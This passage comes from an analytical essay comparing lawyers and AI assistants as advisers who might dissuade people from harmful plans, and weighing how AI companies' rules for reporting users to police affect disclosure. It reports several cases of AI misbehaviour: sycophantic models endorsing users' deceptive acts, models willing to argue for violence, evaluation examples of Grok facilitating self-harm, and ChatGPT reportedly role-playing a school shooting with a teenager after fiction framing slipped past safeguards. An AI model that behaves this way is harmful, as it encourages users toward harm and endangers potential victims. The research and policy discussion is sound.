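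Someone who switches to an unmonitored assistant can't be reported, but unlike someone who stays silent, he might still be talked out of his plan. In the receptive group, the reporting exception silenced 100 people and prevented 204 harms, compared with 240 under confidentiality. If those 100 people took their plans to an unmonitored assistant instead, and it dissuaded 60 of them, as the original adviser would have, the exception would prevent 264 harms, more than confidentiality does. If it dissuaded only 30, the exception would prevent 234, slightly fewer than confidentiality. The two policies would prevent the same number if it dissuaded 36.

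Easy switching could therefore make a chilling effect less harmful than it is with lawyers, provided that the assistants people switch to are reasonably good at steering them away from wrongdoing. They may not be, because anyone can modify a downloaded model, including by removing its tendency to object, and a person who wants privacy to plan a crime may also want help. In the arithmetic above, an assistant that fails to dissuade a user counts as no worse than silence. But if the builder found one that made his false invoices more convincing, the bank would be worse off than if he had told nobody.

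## Whether lawyers and AI assistants turn people away from harm

When the builder tells someone about his false invoices, the bank is no safer unless the listener gets him to act differently. The candor argument assumes that listeners often can. If they can't, his disclosure protects nobody under a rule of secrecy, however freely he talks. Researchers know even less about whether listeners change what people do than about disclosure. The evidence on lawyers consists of a few surveys and some well-documented failures. The evidence on AI assistants includes very large persuasion experiments, but these dealt with political opinions and charity rather than crime.

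### What lawyers do with a client's plan

McGuireWoods' *Confidentiality* quotes the ABA's comment as saying that clients come to lawyers "almost without exception" to find out their rights and what the law allows. Just after that, the comment claims that almost all clients follow their lawyers' advice. People who ask what is legal because they want to obey the law are easy to advise. But the builder wanted a longer loan, and if he mentions the invoices at all, he may be hoping to hear that banks never check.

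Advice is also only one way lawyers affect what clients do. Zacharias (2004), in *Lawyers as Gatekeepers*, lists three others: screening cases and legal arguments, refusing to take part in improper conduct, and disclosing confidences where a rule permits it. A lawyer who won't prepare loan papers that rely on false invoices may stop the fraud without changing the client's mind, and she needs no exception to confidentiality to refuse. Lawyers who remember talking a client out of something may sometimes have stopped the client by refusing to help.

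New Jersey is a good place to study clients who are harder to advise. Under the 1984 version of its confidentiality rule, which New Jersey Courts (2020) describe, a lawyer had to reveal otherwise confidential information to prevent certain crimes by a client. (The state's exception for preventing crimes looks only forward. If a client admits to a crime for which someone else is in prison, her lawyer must keep the secret, because there is no longer an act to prevent.)

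In *Testing the Radical Experiment*, published in 1994, Leslie Levin surveyed New Jersey lawyers about their responses to clients who intended to harm others. Her survey bears more directly on whether lawyers dissuade clients from harm than those by Zacharias and Alexander, which were mostly about what clients disclose. But a lawyer may not know whether she succeeded. If the builder said he would drop the invoices but sent them to the bank anyway, she might never find out, and would count him among the clients she had dissuaded. Answers about reporting may be unreliable too, because a lawyer who stayed silent when the rule required her to speak would have to admit misconduct to answer truthfully.

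Some lawyers may not try hard to dissuade clients from harm. The sociologist Robert Nelson, who studied large Chicago law firms in the 1980s, found that their lawyers rarely opposed clients on questions of principle. Perhaps they had little to oppose, because companies seldom bring plainly criminal plans to large firms. But lawyers who have served the same company for years may also come to see its plans as the company does, and they would then miss some of the cases in which the candor argument depends on their objecting.

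*Doing the Right Thing* (Hinshaw and Alberts, 2011), a study of 734 lawyers, found that about 30% were willing to lie for a client about a material fact, which the ABA's rules forbid. A lawyer who would tell the lie herself is unlikely to talk her client out of it. The majority who would not lie are better placed to object, though a lawyer can refuse to lie and still leave the builder to send the invoices himself.

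None of this gives a usable figure for s, the share of disclosers whom an adviser steers away from a harmful plan, but it suggests that for clients like the builder, s is lower than the ABA's "almost all."

### The OPM Leasing fraud

In 1980 a law firm learned that its client, the computer-leasing company O.P.M. Leasing Services, had committed fraud. The firm kept the fraud secret and continued to help O.P.M. borrow money. Mordecai Weissman had founded the company in 1970 and ran it with his brother-in-law, Myron Goodman. It relied almost entirely on borrowed funds. According to Quimbee's summary of the bankruptcy case, *In re O.P.M. Leasing Services, Inc*, the initials stood for "other people's money."

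When IBM announced a new generation of computers in 1977, customers began canceling their leases on older machines. MoneyWeek's *Great frauds in history* recounts that Weissman and Goodman then borrowed even more, altering and forging contracts with the defense contractor Rockwell to make their business look healthy. They eventually pleaded guilty to defrauding banks and other lenders of more than $210 million.

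The law firm Singer Hutner had been OPM's outside general counsel since 1971. In June 1980 Goodman confessed some of his past frauds to one of its partners. The firm hired lawyers to advise it on its ethical duties, but it kept closing loans for OPM without checking the leases behind them, and some of those loans were fraudulent too. In September it voted to resign and misleadingly described its departure as a mutual decision. Its ethics advisers said it could not warn the lawyers who took over. Those lawyers unwittingly helped OPM close six more fraudulent loans.

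Goodman's confidential confession reached the people who were supposed to act on it, but the fraud continued for months. Part of the reason is that he played down the scale of what he had done, so the firm knew enough to be suspicious but didn't know what was still going on. A guarantee of secrecy can make a client willing to talk but not to tell the whole truth, especially if he still needs his lawyer's help with the next loan.

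The firm also took Goodman's word that he had reformed, or at least acted as though it did. Over the years he repeatedly promised his lawyers, sometimes in tears, that his wrongdoing was behind him, according to The New York Times Magazine's *Ethics and The Law*. He made the same promise to the judge who then sentenced him to 12 years in prison. A lawyer who relies on persuasion has to judge whether it has worked. Singer Hutner could have avoided judging Goodman's sincerity by making each new loan conditional on confirming the lease with the customer, which lawyers can do without revealing a confession.

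His confession had some use, because it came before the firm's decision to resign. MoneyWeek reports that the fraud became impossible to hide after the firm left in late 1980, and OPM was bankrupt by early 1981. If the resignation hastened the collapse, withdrawing help achieved more than the firm's nine years of advice. But the six later loans show that a fraud can continue after a quiet resignation when new lawyers can take over without knowing about it. OPM's bankruptcy trustee had to go through the courts to learn what the firm knew. In June 1981, a year after the confession, a bankruptcy judge ordered Singer Hutner to tell the trustee in confidence, according to an opinion by the federal judge Edward Weinfeld.

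The ABA's current rule would allow a firm in this position to warn the lenders, since the client was using the firm's services to commit the fraud. Under that rule, Goodman might have confessed nothing. The lenders would then have lost any benefit from the firm's resignation, but little else, because the firm's other efforts to stop him had failed.

OPM is a poor test of what an honest and independent lawyer can do. Singer Hutner earned about $7.9 million in fees from the company, and there was substantial evidence that Andrew Reinhard, the lawyer who had brought in the business and later became a partner, eventually joined the fraud knowingly. The case is also famous because it went so badly. When a lawyer quietly talks a client out of a fraud, there is no bankruptcy file to record it, so even a long list of cases like OPM could not show how often lawyers fail.

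### Four responses to a harmful plan

An AI assistant can respond in several ways when a user reveals a harmful plan, and these responses differ in what they can prevent. The table shows four ways an assistant could respond if the builder asked it to write his false invoices.

| Response | What the builder gets | What it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing | No invoices | Harm that depends on the assistant's help |
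| Redirecting | A suggestion to ask for a longer repayment term, or to talk to someone who can help | Harm for which the user would accept a substitute |
| Arguing | An explanation of why it is fraud and how the bank could find out | Harm that the user is not yet set on |
| Playing along | Convincing invoices | Nothing, and it may make the harm worse |

A single reply can combine several of these. The distinction matters because refusal is the easiest to test and is easily mistaken for steering. A builder who writes invoices every week can write fraudulent ones without the assistant. If it refuses and he uses a spreadsheet instead, the refusal has kept the assistant out of the fraud but hasn't protected the bank. If a user wants to make something he doesn't understand, such as a bomb, a refusal could prevent the harm even if it doesn't change his intentions.

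OpenAI said in its April 2026 safety statement that it trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, while still discussing violence for factual, historical or educational purposes. When users are in distress or at risk of self-harm, ChatGPT is supposed to calm the situation, offer local crisis services, encourage them to contact a professional or someone close to them, and in the most serious cases direct them to emergency help. OpenAI describes no comparable effort to talk users out of hurting other people. For users who might do so, the statement mainly describes refusals, bans and, in a few cases, reports to the police.

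A 19-year-old student in Missouri told ChatGPT that he had damaged 17 parked cars on campus and asked, "Will I go to jail?" According to The AZB's *AI Chatbot Crime Confessions Raise Questions Over Privacy and Legal Responsibility*, ChatGPT first told him about the possible consequences of getting caught, then urged him to call 911 when his messages became increasingly aggressive. Investigators later found the conversation on his phone, which he had let them examine, and used it as evidence. He faced felony charges for property damage.

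Urging him to call 911 was a sensible response to someone whose anger was growing, and a human adviser might have done the same. It is unclear from the account whether he called or planned to do anything more, so he can't be counted as someone ChatGPT steered away from harm. The first answer is also interesting because an assistant that honestly answers a question about penalties can reassure a user just as easily as a lawyer can reassure a client. Simon points out that a client who asks about penalties may find them lighter than he feared.

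### Experiments on changing minds

For *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. A version of GPT-4 then argued against those reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Before this experiment, it was reasonable to suspect that people with entrenched beliefs would ignore a chatbot's arguments.

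Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with people who persuade for a living or a hobby. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Measured against a control group who chatted with an AI about something neutral, AI shifted opinions by about 13 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted them by 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. After two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters still shifted opinions by about four points less than the AI did.

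In another of the experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with either AI or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. So the models' advantage extended to decisions that cost participants money.

These results make it hard to deny that software can influence people, but they don't show how often assistants turn users away from harmful plans. Among participants who had at first opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. If assistants turned away half of the users who disclosed a harmful plan, each lost disclosure would mean losing a substantial chance to prevent harm. But participants could change their opinion without committing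 to anything, while the builder would have to give up money that he thinks his firm needs. Someone can also agree that fraud is wrong and commit it anyway. Hackenburg and colleagues note that earlier research found AI's effects on attitudes and on behavior can be uncorrelated.

The donations are behavior, but donating is very different from abandoning a crime. The money came from the researchers, the amount was small, and participants decided as soon as the conversation ended. A person who abandons a harmful plan has to stick to that decision until the opportunity or the motive has gone. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, usually about ten months after the conversation, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the fundraisers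 had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

How much this decay matters depends on the plan. Someone who wants to attack his former girlfriend tonight may no longer be a danger tomorrow if a conversation stops him tonight. The builder can carry out his plan any time before the bank reviews his loan, and he will face the same temptation at the next renewal.

AI's advantage seems to come from supplying many facts quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models made an average of about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When they restricted a model to short messages at human speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. Supplying facts could work on the builder if his plan rests on ignorance. He may not know how easily a bank can telephone the customer named on an invoice, and an assistant can tell him that and a dozen other things within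 seconds. It seems less likely to work on a jealous or humiliated man who already knows that murder is illegal and that the police investigate it.

Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants largely could not tell them apart. An assistant might therefore scare the builder more effectively by exaggerating his chances of going to prison. But this would deceive him for the bank's benefit, and once he or his friends discovered the exaggeration, they would have less reason to believe the next warning.

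These experiments also differ from ordinary use because the researchers instructed the models to persuade people of a particular view. ChatGPT has no such instruction when a user mentions a harmful plan in the middle of a conversation about something else. It has to recognize the plan and then disagree with the person it is supposed to be helping.

### When an assistant agrees with the user

Sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear, makes models less able to turn people away from harm, because someone with a harmful plan usually wants to hear that he is right. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, including when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal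 conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted that model more and were more willing to use it again.

These were everyday quarrels, and a model that takes a user's side against his sister may still object when he talks about stabbing her. But many harmful plans begin with a grievance. The Florida man who confided in ChatGPT wrote about his jealousy and his hope of reconciling with a woman before he wrote about murder. An assistant that had agreed for weeks that she had treated him badly would be poorly placed to object.

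Persuasive ability can also do harm directly. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested whether models would try to persuade someone toward harmful acts when instructed to. Several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, almost always refused when the topic was human trafficking, violence or torture. GPT-4.1 refused to argue for trafficking but tried to persuade on more than 15% of topics involving physical violence. Gemini Flash 2.0 tried to persuade across most of the harmful categories. Some models that would refuse to help with a harmful act were willing to argue for it.

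All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date. The tests also measured attempts to persuade, not whether anyone changed their mind. They still show that developers can train a model to refuse harmful tasks without making it reliably argue against harm. A company that measures only refusals could miss this difference.

Newer tests look at longer conversations with troubled users. *DelusionEval* (2026) scores chatbots on whether they discourage or facilitate violence and self-harm. In one of its examples, an angry user calls GPT-5.4 the devil incarnate, and the model responds with sympathy, invites him to explain what happened, and checks whether he is safe. In other examples, Grok 4 gives replies that the evaluation classifies as facilitating self-harm and violence. The examples illustrate the categories, so they can't show how often either model replies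 in these ways. They do show that replies can differ greatly even among recent models, so a single value of s for "AI" would be misleading.

Both Grok examples come from well into a conversation, at turns 8 and 13. Two examples are too few to draw conclusions about timing, but OpenAI also says that some risks become clear only over a long conversation, when individually harmless messages form a worrying pattern. A brief test with one alarming question may therefore overestimate how well an assistant handles a user who reaches the subject gradually.

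The reported case of the Texas teenager is the clearest failure. According to Mint, he would come home and ask ChatGPT to imagine a shooting at his school with him. It described which victims he would meet and suggested what to say when the police arrived. He also uploaded photographs of cheerleaders he wanted to imagine killing, along with their boyfriends.

The boy gave the assistant a map of his real school and pictures of himself with a gun. Even if the assistant took his story as fiction, it had reason to stop and ask about them. Perhaps he only wanted a violent fantasy. But users can sometimes get around an assistant's safeguards by presenting a request as fiction, as the legal scholar Matthew Trail remarks in The AZB's article. The assistant was always available and the boy talked with it for hours at a time, but as far as anyone has reported, it did not try to dissuade him.

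The candor argument gives no reason to protect a conversation like this one, in which nobody steers the user away from harm. Robert Diab, a Canadian law professor quoted in the same article, suggests judging chatbot conversations by principles like those for alleged accomplices, whose communications generally lack professional privilege. The comparison fits an assistant that helps a user rehearse an attack, but not one that refuses and argues against it. If assistants often played along, potential victims could even be safer when dangerous users disclosed less, because those users would get less encouragement.

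### What gives an adviser influence

A lawyer's influence begins with her training and her relationship with the client. When she tells the builder that his invoices would be fraud, she is using her training to predict what a prosecutor and a judge would say. She knows his business and may have seen him through earlier troubles, so she can remind him what he stands to lose. Hackenburg and colleagues observe that persuasion within an existing relationship can be unusually effective, and that their own participants were talking to strangers. Their results may therefore underestimate how persuasive a trusted lawyer can be.

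The lawyer can also follow up. If the builder promises to ask for a longer repayment term, she will see whether the new loan papers contain the invoices. An assistant usually sees only what he types. He could tell it that he has dropped the plan and then print the invoices, and it would have no way of finding out unless he mentioned them again.

An AI assistant is easier to reach than a lawyer. The builder may see the lawyer twice a year and think about the cost of every question. An angry person can talk to ChatGPT at two in the morning, before he has done anything, and again the next night. This could matter a great deal if the effects of persuasion fade, because a lawyer's warning may wear off before the next appointment. Hackenburg and colleagues think that AI's real-world influence may depend on how often people talk to it.

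But the assistant's availability increases the harm it can do as well as the good. Hours of patient argument might have helped the Texas teenager, but he got hours of role-play instead. A poor lawyer can do much less damage, if only because she isn't available at all hours.

Lawyers and AI assistants can both withhold help, but threatening to do so works only if the help is hard to replace. A lawyer who resigns in the middle of a transaction can alarm a lender, and the client has to find a replacement quickly. OPM found one within weeks or months, but it could not keep the fraud going much longer. When an assistant refuses, the user can rephrase the request or try another model within a minute. Even deactivating an account may accomplish little. After OpenAI deactivated the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account, the attacker opened a second one. Refusing also gives an assistant very little bargaining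 power when the user could do the task himself, as with the builder's invoices.

Law firms and AI companies also have an interest in keeping their clients and users. Singer Hutner, for example, collected fees from OPM. Cheng's finding that people preferred the sycophantic model suggests that an AI company could lose some users by making its assistant more willing to object. A lawyer who helps with a fraud can lose her license, which gives her a personal reason to object. An assistant has no career to protect, so the pressure to object has to come from its developer's training and from lawsuits and regulators' actions against the developer.

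It is unclear whether lawyers or AI assistants are better at turning people away from harm. A skilled, conscientious lawyer seems better placed to turn a client away from a slow financial fraud, because the lawyer can watch what the client does next. An assistant that reliably argues against a violent impulse at night and redirects the user might prevent harm that no lawyer would have heard about in time. This is conjecture, and no study has counted how many users gave up a violent plan after talking to an assistant.

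### Whether the power to report weakens persuasion

Suppose the builder has already told his lawyer about the invoices. Her power to report him can no longer stop him from disclosing them, but it may still affect whether he listens to her. Simon thinks this power would help her dissuade him, because she could threaten to tell the bank. If she can honestly say that she will make the plan fail, she doesn't need to appeal to his conscience or persuade him that the bank checks its invoices.

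The opposing view, which Justice Clark took about therapy in *Tarasoff*, is that an adviser who can report the people she advises loses the trust that made them listen to her. This objection seems stronger for therapists than for lawyers. A patient has to cooperate in treatment for months, and fear of the therapist interferes with that, whereas a lawyer who wants to stop one set of invoices has to persuade the builder only once.

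Robert Burt, a law professor writing about the ABA's proposed Model Rules, argued that a stricter duty to disclose might even increase trust. He thought lawyers and clients already mistrust each other, and that such a duty might make them discuss that mistrust honestly. He accepted that some lawyers would lose their clients' trust by reporting them. His idea is more appealing for a long relationship between two people who need each other than for a first meeting about a loan, where it is harder to imagine the builder having that discussion when he could just leave the invoices out.

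Legislatures have acted as though reporting works better than secrecy, at least for child abuse. Simon points out that most states require therapists to report it, although therapists are the professionals best trained to dissuade someone from harm. These laws reflect what legislators believed, or what they thought voters wanted. The Maryland study suggests that legislators underestimated the effect on disclosure, but it provides little evidence of how well therapists dissuaded the offenders who still came to them.

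Existing studies cannot isolate the effect on persuasion. The rise in homicides that Edwards found under mandatory duties, if it is real, could also come from patients who kept talking to their therapists but stopped listening to them. In the OPM case, lawyers failed without a threat to report, which fits Simon's view, but Singer Hutner hardly used the other powers it had. The New Jersey lawyers Levin studied worked under a mandatory reporting rule, and the criminal defense lawyers among them generally did not tell clients about the exceptions to confidentiality. A lawyer who does this can threaten to report after the client has disclosed his plan, when the threat has the most force and can no longer silence him, but she gets that advantage by misleading him.

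An AI assistant is less able to use such a threat. The builder's lawyer decides whether to report him, so she can tell him that if he drops the invoices, she will have nothing to report. ChatGPT can't promise a user that nobody will report him if he gives up his plan, because OpenAI's software may flag a message during the conversation, and the company's staff decide what happens next.

An assistant could truthfully tell a user that staff may read threats and contact the police. The warning might make him reconsider, particularly if he had thought the conversation was private. It might also lead him to end the conversation or switch to an assistant that nobody monitors. Nobody appears to have tested which happens more often. When companies refer users to the police but their assistants don't mention that possibility, the power to report doesn't help dissuade users during the conversation,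 though those who have heard about referrals elsewhere may already be saying less.

A threat to report a user also makes it harder to know whether persuasion has worked. A user who wants to avoid the police has a reason to write that he was joking or has changed his mind, whether or not it is true. Reviewers who read the whole conversation have to decide whether to believe him. Singer Hutner had to make the same decision about Goodman. It had the advantage of having known him for years, and it chose to accept his promises.

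## Which features of a reporting rule would chill disclosure least

An AI company that reports some of its users has to decide which remarks can trigger a report, who reviews them, who is told about them and what to tell users beforehand. These choices could affect how many people confide in an assistant and, more importantly, which people. In the receptive group of the earlier model, whose members advisers can often dissuade, a reporting exception did better than confidentiality if the people it deterred from confiding could not have been persuaded anyway, but worse if they were still wavering. A good rule therefore avoids deterring waverers, even if it deters some people who have already made up their minds.

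The October 2026 study by Cheon and colleagues, four researchers at universities in Seoul, examines such a rule step by step using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. On this theory, people share information under the norms of a particular setting, so passing it to someone new or using it for a new purpose needs a new justification. A user types something to get an answer, so Cheon and colleagues ask for a separate justification when software scans it for danger, when an employee reads it, when the police receive it, and if a prosecutor uses it to punish the user.

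One paper compared three sets of American rules that let someone break a confidence to prevent harm: HIPAA, the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act, and California's rules for psychotherapists. It used them to develop eight criteria for referrals. A referral must meet the "required" criteria to be justified. A company may depart from a "presumptive" criterion only under a narrow exception that it has published in advance. The "recommended" criteria give users extra protection. The paper then checked 27 public documents from six companies against the criteria.

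| Criterion | Strength | What the six companies disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required | Only OpenAI limits referrals to this |
| Imminent harm | Presumptive | Only OpenAI requires it |
| Identifiable target | Presumptive | None requires it |
| Judgment based on facts, human review, published deciding factors | Required | Only OpenAI says people decide; none publishes the deciding facts |
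| Police hear only about risks to others | Recommended | Only OpenAI says this |
| Minimum information handed over | Required | Only Microsoft says it limits the amount |
| Separate control over use for punishment | Recommended, for the state | Not assessed |
| Notice beforehand, and again after a referral | Required beforehand, recommended after | Only OpenAI explains both its procedure and its criteria; none promises notice after |

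The last column depends on the raters' judgment. All three raters co-wrote the study and followed the same guidelines, so their agreement shows that they applied the guidelines consistently, not that the guidelines are sound. OpenAI does well partly because the raters let its safety notice override its broader privacy policy. If the privacy policy takes precedence, no company narrows its referrals.

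The criteria also concern when a referral is fair, which is a different question from how much it chills disclosure. For evidence of chilling, Cheon and colleagues rely mainly on studies of government surveillance, such as those of what people searched for and read after the Snowden leaks, and they call this evidence analogical. The claims below about disclosure are therefore mostly predictions.

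### Severity, imminence and a target

A reporting rule with a narrower trigger should make people hold back less, because fewer of them would have anything to fear. The best support is Zacharias's finding that far fewer people expected to hold back from a lawyer who promised confidentiality with named exceptions than from one who made no such promise.

A rule limited to serious physical harm would let the builder ask an assistant about his false invoices without risking a referral. The bank would then rely entirely on the assistant to dissuade him. Cheon and colleagues accept this, because under their criteria a risk to property alone never justifies a referral.

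A rule that allows reports only when harm is imminent should also discourage disclosure less, because a user who gives up his plan removes the ground for reporting him. Maryland's law required therapists to report abuse that had already happened, so an offender could not avoid a report by resolving to stop. An imminence rule also leaves time for persuasion when the danger is still weeks away.

But a rule that requires imminence can miss real attackers. OpenAI did not report the Tumbler Ridge attacker because it found no credible and imminent plan. Cheon and colleagues therefore waive this requirement when the date or target is unclear, provided that the conversation shows concrete means and preparations, such as getting a weapon, and a person confirms that the user intends to attack and realistically could. Someone who tells ChatGPT that he would like to kill his manager would still not be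 reported for saying so. If he added that he had bought a rifle and watched where she parks, the company could report him.

OpenAI's current standard is looser and can cover a user who never states a target, means or timing. Cheon and colleagues worry that this moves toward reporting people for what they might do. A looser standard will catch some attackers whom the narrow exception misses. But angry people who have prepared nothing will also have more reason to keep quiet, and they are probably the easiest to dissuade.

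Requiring an identifiable target probably matters less to disclosure, since most people with a serious plan already know whom they want to hurt. The requirement mainly helps by screening out vague expressions of rage, which reduces mistaken reports.

### Who reads the conversation and who hears about it

Human review could increase or reduce disclosure. Novelists and people who joke about violence should feel safer if trained staff check what the software flags. But, as Lucas's experiment suggested, a user may confide less just because a person might read his messages. Cheon and colleagues require human review anyway, since a wrong referral can end in arrest and somebody should be responsible for it. A company could limit users' embarrassment by letting staff read only the conversations that the software has flagged. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, expects companies to restrict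 access this way if the law gives them a duty to warn.

Cheon and colleagues recommend reporting risks of self-harm to crisis or emergency services and involving the police only for risks to others. This should encourage suicidal users to talk, because the patients Richards and colleagues interviewed had hidden their thoughts partly because they feared an overreaction. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, though it later made a possible exception for teenagers in acute distress. The other five companies' documents do not rule out referring self-harm cases to the police.

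For threats against others, *Danger Was Flagged, but Not Reported*, a commentary on the Tumbler Ridge case, proposes that companies send worrying conversations to trained threat-assessment professionals at an independent commission. Users might fear an interview with these professionals less than a visit from armed officers, but they might see no difference if the professionals can call the police. In Tran and colleagues' survey, the recipient of a report hardly mattered, but the survey can't settle this question because it did not ask about in-person visits.

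People can still fear a report that goes to a gentler recipient. Many teenagers would rather a stranger learned their secrets than their parents did. Meta has people check flagged chats before it alerts parents that a teenager may be thinking of self-harm, but it alerts parents even when the teenager's intent is ambiguous. OpenAI's alerts to adults' trusted contacts seem less likely to deter disclosure, because the user picks the contact and the contact does not receive the transcript.

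### What the police receive and how they may use it

A referral can give the police months of messages, as happened in the Florida stalking case. People who confide in an assistant for that long may also have written about their debts, drinking and relatives. Cheon and colleagues would limit a referral to relevant excerpts and whatever the police need to identify the user, and require legal process for the rest. Anthropic's terms are much broader, covering information "including but not limited to Inputs, Outputs, or Actions." Microsoft promises "limited information" without defining it.

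If the company hands over less information, users should be more willing to discuss the circumstances around a plan, and an assistant could often learn of a grievance early from those discussions. The evidence for this is thin. Tran and colleagues' respondents objected less to sharing when the company removed identifying details, but the police cannot stop someone they cannot identify. An excerpt can also mislead if it omits the assistant's side of the conversation, as the Brazilian farmer's lawyer complained.

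Whether a conversation can be used to punish the user may matter more. A man who wants help to stop himself takes a much bigger risk by confiding if his words are themselves a crime, as they might be in Florida. Cheon and colleagues propose that a judge review a referred conversation before prosecutors can use it to punish the user for the conversation itself. The judge could ask whether the referral met the criteria and whether the user had done anything beyond typing. The idea comes from a federal law that keeps records of addiction treatment out of criminal cases against the patient unless the patient consents or a court orders otherwise.

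The Maryland study gives this some support, because the prospect of criminal penalties apparently kept offenders out of treatment. But those men feared punishment for abuse they had already committed, which the proposed review would not cover. Prosecutors could still use a chat as evidence of another crime under the ordinary rules. The review would mainly protect people who have only talked so far, who are the candor argument's main concern. Only legislatures can create such a review, so a company that promised it to users today would be misleading them.

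### The notice dilemma

A clear warning lets people decide what to reveal before they reveal it. The Florida woman who used Claude as a diary apparently had no idea that employees could read it, which seems unfair even if the report was justified. Cheon and colleagues require advance notice for this reason. But the warning may also make people disclose less, which is what makes a reporting rule harmful.

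In the earlier model, telling users about a reporting rule can conflict sharply with preventing harm. If a company secretly reports users in the receptive group, all 400 would-be disclosers keep talking, and persuasion and reports together prevent 272 harms, compared with 240 under confidentiality. If the company announces the rule and a quarter of them fall silent, the total drops to 204, so reporting improves on confidentiality in this group only while users are unaware of it. In the stubborn group, announcing the rule also reduces the number of harms prevented, from 260 to 195, but that is still well above the 120 under confidentiality.

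Even a company with good motives could have reason to keep its reporting rule secret, but the secret is hard to keep because arrests become news. In the receptive group, users would have to be unaware of the rule more than 53% of the time for a secret rule to do better than confidentiality. If users felt deceived when they found out, and 50% of them stopped disclosing instead of 25%, that figure would rise to about 76%. A company that reports a few hundred people every three months can't count on users staying unaware that often.

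Most companies have kept their reporting policies vague. People who never read the policies stay candid, at least until they see a related arrest on the news. Those who do read them can't tell what would be reported, so vagueness could silence harmless people as well as dangerous ones.

Ford's trial with teenagers offers a little evidence for stating a reporting rule clearly. More students would return to the doctor who promised confidentiality with conditions (62%) than to the one who did not mention it (53%). A limited promise may therefore reassure people more than silence does, although the difference could be due to chance. Teenagers in a doctor's office may also expect less privacy than people typing alone to an AI.

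One objection to a precise warning is that dangerous people will say just too little to be reported. If a user knows that giving a target, a weapon and a date will get him reported, he can leave out the date. Cheon and colleagues would have companies publish which facts lead to a report but not how their software detects them, which helps only a little. A better reply is that someone who leaves out the date has still said he wants to hurt a person, so the assistant can try to dissuade him. Under a vague rule, he might have said nothing.

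The timing of the warning could matter as much as its wording. Few people remember a privacy policy, but a lawyer can explain the exceptions to confidentiality when a client seems about to say something she might have to reveal. ChatGPT already does something similar with trusted contacts by telling the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It could also tell an angry user that staff may report preparations for an attack, but that he can talk about his anger without being reported. No published experiment seems to have tested whether such a warning would keep him talking or make him leave. The warning would also have to be true, and OpenAI's standard is currently too flexible to guarantee that he won't be reported for talking about his anger.

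Notifying users after a referral is easier to defend, because by then the notice can't stop them from confiding. Cheon and colleagues recommend it once the danger has passed. Five of the six companies have a policy of telling users when a government asks for their data, but none says it will tell them about its own referrals.

### Privilege, duties and transparency

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called for an "AI privilege" that would protect conversations with an assistant the way the law protects conversations with a doctor or lawyer. People increasingly ask assistants the questions they would put to professionals, and the *Heppner* ruling shows how those questions can be used as evidence against them. A privilege would help a driver who wants to know whether running a red light has ruined his case.

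A privilege would do much less for someone worried about a referral, because it need not stop a company from volunteering information. Altman himself has allowed for human review of threats to someone's life. Wigmore's test is also hard to meet, since people already confide in assistants without a privilege. But few of them know that courts can obtain their chats, so the case for a privilege may grow stronger as they find out.

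Lior, a law professor, wants courts to consider a narrow duty to protect or warn, modeled on the one that *Tarasoff* imposed on therapists. By her count, 29 American states now impose such a duty on therapists and 17 more permit them to warn. She argues that such a duty would fit AI companies more easily in one respect, because they have usually made a much weaker promise of confidentiality than the one a therapist breaks by warning a victim.

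That explains why a duty would wrong users less, but not why they would keep talking. They may confide in assistants partly because they don't realize how weak the promise is, and they would learn this from a well-publicized duty. Lior acknowledges other problems, including that violence is hard to predict and that there would likely be many false alarms. A broad duty might also tempt companies to stop monitoring so that they could plead ignorance, though she expects courts to recognize the tactic.

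She proposes a narrow duty, tied to conversations that software has already flagged. She points to *Gavalas v. Google*, in which a father is suing over his son's suicide. According to his complaint, Google's systems flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks, and the company never restricted it. If that is accurate, the son had already disclosed a great deal, and the problem was the lack of a response. A duty to respond need not include calling the police, and a duty that requires less should chill disclosure less.

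Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, would rather require companies to explain themselves than require them to report users. In the days after the Tumbler Ridge killings became a political issue, he told BetaKit (*OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy puts balance between privacy and public*) that OpenAI's high threshold for reporting "sounds quite reasonable," but that nobody should need a minister to meet with executives to learn what it is. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) made this case in a national newspaper, and he has since argued for an AI Transparency Act in *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 259*. He fears that regulating chatbots through online-harms law would revive the surveillance concerns that sank an earlier Canadian proposal.

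Publishing the threshold for reporting would let users see it and let outsiders, including legislators and victims' families, criticize it before another attack. Publication would not by itself have changed the decision about the Tumbler Ridge account, which fell below a threshold that Geist considers reasonable. Nor would it satisfy someone who thinks that threshold was wrong.

Miers and Yeh, in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, use the candor argument most directly. They say people talk openly to chatbots about suicide because they don't expect anyone to intervene against their will. If every later death can bring a lawsuit, they argue, companies will push crisis hotlines at the first sign of distress or end the conversation. Users who were willing to talk then lose the chance to. Miers and Yeh would consider shielding companies from liability so that the companies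 keep improving how their assistants handle such conversations.

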